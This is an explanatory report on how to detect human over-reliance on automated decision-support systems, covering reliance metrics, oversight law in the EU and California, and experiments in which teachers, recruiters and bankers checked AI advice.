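# How to Check Whether People Trust an Automated Decision-Support System Too Much

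## Over-trust and the checks meant to catch it

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, prediction or recommendation to the person who formally makes the decision. Judges receive estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend, doctors receive flags on scans, and recruiters receive ranked lists of applicants. This works well only if the person knows roughly when the system is right. People who take a system's advice every day may come to overestimate its reliability, a mistake called over-trust.

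Suppose a neighbour phones a child-welfare office about the family next door, and a caseworker has to decide whether to send someone to the house. Her screen shows the call notes and a low risk score, 3 on a scale of 1 to 20. The notes mention that the child's father has moved back in. Without the score she would have ordered a visit, but she sees the 3 and closes the case.

Nobody can tell from this alone whether she made a mistake. The score may draw on hospital and school records that she has never seen, in which case deferring to it was sensible. Or the father's return may be missing from the database, in which case she disregarded an important fact that the system didn't have. If so, this was over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when one would have done better without it. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance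 means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An employer can't achieve this just by instructing people to do it, because they would have to tell when the advice is right, and a person who could always do that would not need the system.

Trust is a belief and reliance is behaviour, and a person can have either without the other. The caseworker may think the score is rubbish and follow it anyway, because a visit to a low-scoring family needs a supervisor's signature and the supervisor is on leave. She may also trust the score far too much and still order the visit, because office rules require one whenever a call concerns a baby. Anyone who inferred her decisions from her stated trust, or her trust from the log of her decisions, would be wrong in both cases. The distinction affects the remedy, because training might correct excessive trust but would not remove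 the need for a supervisor's signature.

Automation bias, the term used in legislation, is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Writers do not always separate belief from behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), for example, describe it in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* both as over-reliance and as a tendency to trust a system's suggestions without justification. Because it is a tendency, it shows only over many decisions. One closed case cannot establish it, not least because nobody recorded what the caseworker would have decided alone. Formal measures of reliance are largely attempts to recover that missing decision.

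### Three families of check

The most familiar check is the reviewer's power to override the system. A reviewer sees the system's output and may accept or change it, and an override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. She considers each case before the decision takes effect, using the output, the file and anything else she knows. That outside knowledge is the best argument for having a reviewer. But this check relies on the person whose trust is in doubt, and a reviewer who trusts the system too much won't override it when it is wrong. Managers can compute an override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers depart from, but a rate near zero is equally consistent with a superb system and an inattentive reviewer. A more direct test is a planted error, a deliberately wrong output added to the reviewer's work to see whether she notices it.

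An independent audit is an examination of a system, or of its use, by someone who neither built nor operates it. Auditors usually work before launch or at intervals afterwards, and they look at many cases together, using whatever records, documentation and test access the builder and operator provide. They can find patterns that no individual caseworker could see, such as scores that are too low for families who recently moved from another county and left their records behind. Their findings depend heavily on whether they examine the system or its use. An auditor who examines only the software may correctly report that it is accurate without learning whether staff would notice its errors.

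Another check is an appeal by the person the decision affects, which comes after the decision and concerns a single case. That person often knows the relevant facts better than anyone else but almost nothing about the system. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, which can be much weaker than the formal right to do so. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewing body reverses. It differs from the share of all decisions that are wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. In the caseworker's office, for example, parents may well appeal a visit they think unjustified, but a small child who should have had a visit and did not will not file an appeal.

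These families sort checks by who carries them out, whereas *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts human oversight by the level at which it operates. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. One of the paper's examples is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Real-time oversight aims to stop or change single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects the software's report on a patient. Systemic oversight works on aggregates, over days or weeks, as when a designer notices that the model's performance is drifting and retrains it, or changes the task or the organisation around it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer reads reports from patients and orders retraining. One person can hold more than one role,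 and a radiologist who repeatedly finds a fault she cannot fix can report it to the people who can.

The layers only partly match the families. Override is real-time oversight. But the designer who watches for drift helped build the system, so even careful monitoring is not an independent audit, and the compliance officer works for the hospital. Patients, the people affected, have no layer of their own and only supply reports that somebody else may act on. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge layers beyond their three, including legal provisions, so this omission is more a matter of scope than an error. Still, for catching over-trust, the three layers leave out the one participant who has no working relationship with the system.

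The framework is more useful for explaining why a reviewer might fail. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The cue has to be available to her, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible intervention. For the caseworker, these conditions become concrete questions. Do the call notes appear on the same screen as the score? Does she spot the line about the father? Does she realise that the score may not reflect it? May she order a visit despite a low score, and is anybody free to make it? If the answer to any of these is no and the office still holds her responsible for the outcome, it has what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

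They also distinguish three standards for oversight. The lowest is that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The middle one is that the person detects bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where person and system together outperform either alone, and this is the standard that requires appropriate reliance. In public arguments about "a human in the loop", people rarely specify which standard they mean.

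### What makes a system hard to challenge

Every one of these checks depends on somebody being in a position to show that an output is wrong. A system is hard to challenge when one or more of the following hold:

1. The right answer is unknown, or arrives late.
2. Nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the output.
3. The reviewer is less accurate than the system.
4. Disagreeing is costly, or brings a penalty.
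5. Law or custom presumes that the machine is correct.

All five are matters of degree, and they do different kinds of damage.

An unknown answer is probably the most serious problem, because it leaves no standard for judging the advice wrong. If the office takes a child into care, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for some decisions. A court, for example, can see whether a released defendant reoffends but not whether a jailed one would have. Laux and Ruschemeier raise the same difficulty as a problem of legal proof. Showing that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing the undistorted outcome, which is difficult or impossible to establish for many oversight decisions.

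When people complain of a "black box", they usually mean that a system's reasoning is hidden. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this as a reason for legislating, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and so hard to assess whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. The obstacle may be technical, a trade secret, or just a screen that displays only a number. Hidden reasoning hurts the reviewer and the appellant more than the auditor, who can sometimes do without reasons by comparing thousands of scores with what happened later, provided those outcomes were recorded.

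Suppose that the reviewer is less accurate than the system. The system is right in 90 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the caseworker, alone, is right in 80. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees, the office ends up with her accuracy. With only two options, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her overrides help only when more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong. She therefore has to pick out the rare cases in which a system with 90 per cent accuracy is more likely to be wrong than right. The father's return might mark such a case if she has reason to think that it never reached the database, but a vague unease probably isn't enough. If she cannot pick such cases out, she will be most accurate if she agrees every time, which looks exactly like over-reliance to an observer.

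Even people who know that an output is doubtful may follow it because challenging it is difficult or risky. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from above can make it rational for officials to go along with a system, and warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgement. Fear of blame also discourages officials from overriding a system, since a caseworker who wrongly follows the score can point to it in her defence, but takes the blame alone if she wrongly overrides it. People who want to challenge a decision about themselves face fees, months of waiting, and sometimes the fear of annoying an agency that they will need again.

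A formal presumption is a rule of evidence, such as the presumption in English courts that a computer was working properly unless someone gives evidence to the contrary. An informal presumption develops without a rule, when one official copies the score into a file and the next reads it as a fact about the family. By the time anybody objects, the person with the least access to the evidence has to prove the score wrong.

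### What the law requires

Legislators in the European Union and California have written parts of these checks into law, but as of December 2026 two of the three most relevant provisions do not yet apply.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other legislation authorises, though under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The article does not seem to cover the caseworker's decision, since she closed the file herself, but it is up to the courts to decide how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The Commission has proposed to amend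 the article, which remains unchanged for now. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change. Governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament must wait until the Parliament has settled its own position.

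Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications and scoring credit, and some tools that control access to public services. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must deliver it in a form that lets human overseers understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may come to follow the output automatically or rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement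 as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They question its decision to make the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, because the bias occurs in the office of the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), where workload and management shape it. The deployer's main duty is to choose overseers with the necessary competence. Awareness is also a modest target, since Article 14 itself sets no limit on how many wrong outputs reviewers may let through and does not require anyone to test the reviewers.

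These requirements do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists by purpose in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A benefits office that already uses a high-risk scoring tool could therefore keep using it for more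 than three years before Article 14 applies.

California's SB 947 is narrower and in some ways more demanding. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and must drop the output if the human cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee then receives a written notice that names a human contact, and may request a description of the personal data the system used. In enforcement proceedings over the corroboration rules, once the other side shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that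 it followed the law. This burden of proof is close to the reverse of a presumption that the machine is correct. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

The legislature narrowed workers' rights under the statute before passing it. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would have given workers a copy of their last twelve months of data and let them sue for damages. The enacted version gives them the description, leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and creates no right to have the employer reconsider the decision. The corroboration duty also has a weakness, because the human may use personnel files, peer reviews or interviews, but may also use the same data that went into the output. A manager who rereads the attendance records behind a poor score and agrees that they look poor has probably done what the statute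 requires, even if the records were wrong.

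## How over-reliance is defined and measured

The simplest way to find out what the caseworker would have decided alone is to ask her before she sees the score. She reads the call notes, writes down a decision, looks at the score, and decides again. Psychologists used this method to study advice between people long before anyone applied it to software.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a measure on this procedure. In a yes-or-no decision the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They keep the four in which the first answer and the advice differ:

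| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Over many cases, the four outcomes yield two rates. Relative self-reliance is how often a person ends up right when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. A person who never changes their mind scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, while a person who adopts every recommendation scores 0 on self-reliance and 1 on AI reliance.

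Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the software's verdict kept a correct first answer 72 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong, but changed a wrong first answer only 30 per cent of the time when the advice was right. Under-reliance was therefore the larger problem, and a researcher who counted only the wrong recommendations people accepted would have missed it.

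The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, had 46 people diagnose imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two versions of an advice system. One version had learned from equal numbers of each disease, and the other from far too many dengue cases. The researchers chose test cases so that both versions were right half the time. With the skewed version, participants were better at resisting wrong advice (a self-reliance rate of 0.75, against 0.58 with the balanced one), but they accepted right advice in only 12 per cent of the cases where they needed it, against 55 per cent. Many had apparently noticed that the skewed version favoured dengue and stopped following its advice, which could look like healthy scepticism if only the self-reliance rate were measured.

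### When the first answer and the advice agree

Suppose the caseworker first writes "no visit", then sees the low score and closes the case. She may have ignored the score, or she may have been about to reread the line about the father and stopped because the score supported her answer. Her first answer, the advice and her final answer would be the same in either case, so they don't show whether she relied on the system. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases for this reason. They also exclude the unusual case in which a person abandons an answer that she and the system shared, since it is hard to say whom she was relying on.

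The exclusion discards a lot of data. If the caseworker alone is right in 80 per cent of cases, the system is right in 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 740 of every 1,000 cases. In 720 of those both are right and in 20 both are wrong. Almost three quarters of her cases therefore provide no evidence about reliance. If the system does harm mainly by reassuring people who were already making a mistake, this method cannot detect it.

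Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have already worked through a case may rely on the advice less than people who see it at once, or may cling to the answer they have just given, and this could partly explain the low 30 per cent. The system also comes to influence the first answers, which are supposed to show what people think without it. Von Felten and colleagues found that users of the skewed system diagnosed dengue more and more often as the trials went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice.

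### One override rate, two very different reviewers

Few offices record reviewers' answers from before they see the system's, but most could count how often reviewers override the system. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a system that is right in 900 of them.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Right at the end |
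|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Reviewer A overrides exactly the 100 wrong recommendations. Reviewer B overrides 100 recommendations at random. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, on average she corrects 10 wrong ones and replaces 90 right ones with wrong decisions, which leaves 900 + 10 − 90 = 820 correct decisions. Reviewer C overrides nothing.

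A and B both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but A is perfect and B does worse than an office with no reviewer. The rate alone therefore cannot show whether reviewers trust the system too much or use good judgement. A manager who expects staff to override a tenth of cases because the system errs in a tenth would be satisfied with B and would send C for retraining, although C gets 80 more cases right than B.

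Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how wide the range is. When a system is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer follows it 90 per cent of the time, her final accuracy can lie anywhere between 80 and 100 per cent. With 70 per cent for both figures, the range runs from 40 to 100. For a reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, they give a simple formula:

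expected accuracy = (share followed × system's accuracy) + (share overridden × system's error rate)

For Reviewer B this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the system is right more than half the time, overriding it indiscriminately can't be expected to improve on its accuracy.

A manager who also knows how many final decisions were right can fill in the whole row of the table. B made 100 overrides and 80 fewer right decisions than the system, so 10 of her overrides must have been good and 90 bad. But it is difficult to find out how many decisions were right.

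Even a measure that takes the correct answers into account can mislead if it combines accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice into one score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which participants relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations did not improve their ability to catch errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance.

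### Relying too much, or relying in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contradiction in how researchers use the term "over-reliance". People with advice often do better than people alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet researchers also find that most of these people's mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, and they call that over-reliance. Both can be true. For example, if a reviewer accepts 80 of the system's 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 70 of its 900 right ones, she gets 850 cases right. She would have got 900 right by always following the system, but 80 of her 150 mistakes came from following it.

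Their solution is to define reliance first, without any judgement about whether it is good. It is the probability that a person goes with the advice, counting only cases in which the advice differs from her own answer:

reliance = Pr(final answer = advice | advice ≠ own answer)

To judge whether that probability is too high, Guo and colleagues compare the reviewer with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same file, the reviewer's own answer and the advice. The rational decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff may be the number of right decisions, or it may count a missed case of abuse as far worse than an unnecessary visit. The rational decision-maker's average payoff is the benchmark, because nobody who has the same information and must choose between the two answers can expect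 to do better.

The appropriate level of reliance is how much a rational decision-maker would rely on the system. A person who relies on it more than that over-relies, and one who relies on it less under-relies. By this definition, over-reliance describes a person's decisions as a whole, so it can't be identified from a single decision.

Guo and colleagues also define a baseline, which is the score a rational decision-maker would get by choosing the better of two policies, always following the system or always following the human, without looking at individual cases. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person and the system can add, and they use it as their unit.

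A reviewer may fall short of the benchmark because she follows the advice too often or too rarely, or because she follows it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. To split the lost payoff between these two causes, Guo and colleagues calculate an intermediate score, which is what the rational decision-maker would achieve if she had to follow the advice exactly as often as the reviewer does but could choose the best cases in which to follow it.

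reliance loss = (benchmark − intermediate score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (intermediate score − reviewer's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reviewers B and C lose decisions for different reasons. The example has no first answers, so we treat every case as a choice between the system's answer and its opposite, and assume that the files contain enough for an ideal reader to spot all 100 errors. The benchmark is then 1,000 correct decisions and the baseline is 900. Reviewer B follows the advice in 90 per cent of cases, which is the appropriate level, so she has no reliance loss. The 180 decisions she loses are all discrimination loss (1.8 units). Reviewer C always follows the advice. An ideal reader who had to do the same would also get 900 right, so the 100 decisions C loses are all reliance loss (1 unit). C is the only one of the three who over-relies, but she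 gets 80 more decisions right than B.

If the files contain no sign of the system's errors, an ideal reader would, like C, follow the system every time. C would then be relying on it appropriately, and A must have known something that was not in the files. So before calling C over-reliant, an observer has to establish what she could have noticed, as well as what she decided and what the true outcomes were.

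Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with a system about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the advice more than they should have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, because people accepted advice on the wrong questions. If the same is true at work, telling staff to be more sceptical would improve performance little, as would the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to promote. Staff would need help recognising the cases where the system tends to fail.

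The method is risky to copy when each case is a unique text, because nobody has seen enough identical cases to know how likely the advice was to be wrong in a given case. Guo and colleagues' main calculations treat the data as if the ideal reader could tell which answer was right in every case. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the discrimination loss. Their conclusions held when they checked them by grouping similar cases together.

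### Would she have done better alone?

In everyday speech, over-reliance usually concerns a single decision. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) uses the term similarly, saying that a person over-relies when she tries to follow advice on a problem that she would solve more effectively on her own. A person can therefore accept a wrong recommendation without over-relying. For example, a junior doctor who accepts a false diagnosis of a heart murmur does not over-rely if she would have got it wrong anyway, because she lost nothing by following the advice.

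An organisation that uses this definition has to decide what "more effectively" means. A caseworker who would reach a slightly better decision after three hours with the file may not be more effective than one who accepts the score and moves on to the next family. Hunter and colleagues also include a middle category, where the person and the system would do about equally well, and they regard following the advice in these cases as harmless. They propose detecting over-reliance by planting errors to create problems that the person should be able to solve better alone.

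The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same person. The caseworker described earlier is right in 80 per cent of cases and the system in 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she follows the system every time, then in 80 of 1,000 cases she accepts a wrong answer where she would have been right, so judged case by case she over-relies 80 times. But if she had worked alone, she would have got 180 cases wrong that the system got right. On Guo and colleagues' definition, she over-relies only if she could have identified those 80 cases from the files or her own first answers.

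Much of this disagreement is about hindsight. If "would solve more effectively" refers to how a particular case turned out, the definition counts some decisions as over-reliance even though they were sensible when the user made them. If it refers to how well the user usually does on problems of that kind, the definition is much closer to Guo and colleagues', because the user should then defer wherever the system is usually better. Hunter and colleagues do not say which they mean, though their comparison with a user's "baseline performance" suggests usual ability. The hindsight reading is useful for finding out how much harm a system does, but it is a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

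### When the right answer never appears

Every measure described so far can be used only when the right answers are known. Experimenters know them because they choose the questions. A court or child-welfare office often has to wait for outcomes, and it sees only some of them because its own decisions affect which outcomes can be observed, a problem called selective labels.

Suppose that a system recommends release for 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail for 300. The judge overrides 50 recommendations of each kind, so she releases 650 people as advised and another 50 against advice. The court can later see which of these 700 people committed a new offence, or at least which were arrested again. It cannot see what the 300 people in jail would have done if released. If 15 of the 50 people she released against advice are arrested again, 35 of those overrides count as good and 15 as bad. The court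 has no such record for the 50 people she jailed against advice, so it cannot tell how good those overrides were.

Outcomes for similar defendants who were released give only a rough estimate of how many of the 50 jailed defendants would have reoffended. If one in ten of the released defendants with the same score reoffended, perhaps five of the 50 would have. But the judge may have acted on information missing from the system's data, such as hearing one of the 50 threaten a witness, in which case the true figure is higher than five. She may also have jailed them because she disliked their manner, which would be no reason to expect a higher figure. A measure of reliance is supposed to distinguish between these explanations, but the records look identical in both cases.

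Using old cases with known outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem of measuring over-reliance. Participants in one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. An experimenter can score such predictions only for defendants who were released, so those whom judges considered most dangerous are likely to be missing.

For some kinds of advice, no later event would show whether a person was right to rely on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures don't work for large language models, which produce long texts that may be partly right. If a model drafts a summary of a family's history, the caseworker may keep its account of the school records, delete a sentence about the mother and adopt its alarmed tone without noticing, so it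 isn't clear what would count as following the advice. Older measures work at best for numerical advice. The "weight of advice", for example, is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the gap between it and their first estimate. If a caseworker first estimates a risk of 12, sees a 4 and settles on 6, she has moved six of the eight points, or 75 per cent. This figure describes how much she relied on the advice but doesn't show whether that was wise.

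For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relies on the model and does not achieve what they wanted. This seems too broad, because it would include people who followed good advice and were unlucky, and people who would have failed anyway. Their proposal to track whether users check sources and ask follow-up questions is more practical, because an office does not need to know the right decision to count how often staff open the hospital record behind a summary. The count would still not show whether they opened it in the cases that mattered.

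### When the system is better than the reviewer

With a weaker reviewer, the cases that can reveal over-reliance become rare. Over-reliance in the four-outcome sense can occur only when the person's first answer is right and the advice is wrong. For the caseworker who is right 80 per cent of the time, using a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, that is 80 cases in 1,000. If the vendor raises the system's accuracy to 99 per cent, the number falls to 8. Somebody who handles 200 cases a year would then meet one or two, too few for a supervisor to estimate a rate.

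Researchers usually get enough usable cases by showing people far more wrong advice than they would meet at work. The software in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86 per cent accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Their participants, who were right about 55 per cent of the time alone, were therefore working with a system no better than they were. Challenging advice is hardest in the opposite situation, when the system is more accurate than the person.

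The rates are also easy to misread when the system is more accurate than the person. Schemmer and colleagues found that, without explanations, people resisted wrong advice 72 per cent of the time and accepted right advice 30 per cent of the time. If the caseworker had the same rates, then in 1,000 cases she would keep her right answer in about 58 of the 80 where only the system was wrong. But she would also reject right advice in about 126 of the 180 where only she was wrong at first. She would finish with roughly 832 right, which is better than her own 800 but well below the 900 the system would have got right alone. A manager who looked only at her resistance to wrong advice would probably think she was using the system well.

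Guo and colleagues' framework is also hard to apply when the system is much more accurate than the people using it. They reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, in which the system was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained very little from consulting them. The benchmark was therefore barely above the baseline. The framework measures mistakes in units of that gap, so ordinary mistakes look enormous, and a gap of zero would make the calculation impossible. In such a setting, it may be more useful to ask whether the office needs a reviewer for accuracy at all, or wants one for another reason, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

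### Asking people whether they trust the system

Questionnaires are cheap, can be used when the correct decisions are unknown, and don't require staff to change how they work. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of which also asked people to rate things such as trust, confidence or usefulness. They concluded that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. For example, a person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with her.

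The review does not pool the results into a single figure, but individual experiments give some idea of the size of the gap. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the system's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The relationship is real but much too weak to identify which members of staff over-rely on a system.

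A stronger correlation between trust scores and reliance would not necessarily help identify over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more were slightly more likely to accept right advice and slightly less likely to resist wrong advice. A high trust score could therefore mean that the system was helping someone or misleading them. Questionnaires can also miss changes in behaviour. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words behind the software's verdict, participants accepted right advice 39 per cent of the time instead of 30, but their average trust rating hardly changed.

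A log of decisions doesn't record what users believe, so anyone who wants to measure over-trust itself has to ask them. "How many of the system's last 100 recommendations do you think were right?" might be a better question than "Do you trust the system?", because a manager who knows the true number can compare it with the user's answer. The comparison would show whether the user overestimates the system in general, but not whether she can recognise a wrong recommendation when she sees one.

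Behavioural measures are also inconsistent. Raees and Papangelis found three competing schemes in the 22 studies. Ten studies used the older approach, which counts accepting any wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person's first answer was equally wrong. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which excludes that case, and two used a scheme based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. Another limitation is that twenty of the studies tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work, and about a third simulated the system instead of using a real one.

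## Controlled experiments: do professionals notice wrong advice?

Most experiments on reliance have tested novices, who may miss a wrong recommendation because they don't know the subject. Recent experiments have tested teachers, recruiters, bankers and doctors, who should do better because they can check the advice against their own experience. Some still left obvious errors uncorrected, while others made too little use of advice that was better than their own judgement.

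### Teachers and a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, recruited 1,339 working teachers across Greece and gave each of them one student's exercise to mark. The exercise had five answers and came with a list stating whether each was correct. It already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh condition, four answers were correct, so the student deserved 8. In the lenient condition, only one was correct, so the student deserved 2. Some teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the 5, and the others read that an AI system had.

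The researchers measured the gap between the grade each teacher then gave and the grade the student deserved. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who counted the correct answers had a gap of 0.

| Condition | Deserved grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
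| Lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had made it. The paper's headline figure, a gap 22 per cent larger, is adjusted for county, subject and teacher characteristics. The unadjusted difference in averages is 0.2 points, or about 14 per cent. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The interval for that result is wide, but the AI label mattered more for harsh grades in a test that pooled both conditions. Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, does not mention the lenient condition.

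The label's effect is small compared with the errors that teachers left under either label. Even teachers who thought a colleague had been too harsh, and who had the answer key, ended up on average 1.4 points from the deserved grade, nearly half the original error. Some of this may reflect marking philosophy, since a teacher might think a 2 too discouraging for any student. The experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggested grade, so it shows how much the word "AI" adds to teachers' deference but not how much they defer in total.

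On average, these teachers were neutral or negative about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated its ability to grade fairly at 0.03, their willingness to let it grade at −1.03, and the ethics of letting it do so at −1.33. In their comments, several pointed out that software has no information about a student's illness or family troubles. Yet they corrected the harsh AI grade less than the identical grade from a colleague. Asking them about their trust in AI would have suggested that they were at risk of trusting it too little.

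Goulas and colleagues think that teachers, though wary of AI graders, corrected them less because they took strictness as a sign of competence. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the effect in the harsh condition. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the grader only after they had marked the work, so the ratings may partly be justifications. They also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to the AI because it seemed more able.

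The effect of the label was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so a school shouldn't choose its reviewers on this basis. But the result gives some reason to doubt that enthusiasts for the technology are the best people to check it.

### Recruiters and lenders who "ignored" a biased system

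The teachers were given advice that was wrong by a known amount. An experiment from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, instead tested advice that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

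Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair as an employee or a borrower. About a third decided alone, a third used the fair version and a third used the generic one. Their earnings depended on how well one of the people they chose performed. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

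An early project page, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", and the published paper supports this. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either version of the software.

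Yet the generic version changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair version, and the generic version turned it into a preference for men. The generic version also shifted choices against Italian applicants.

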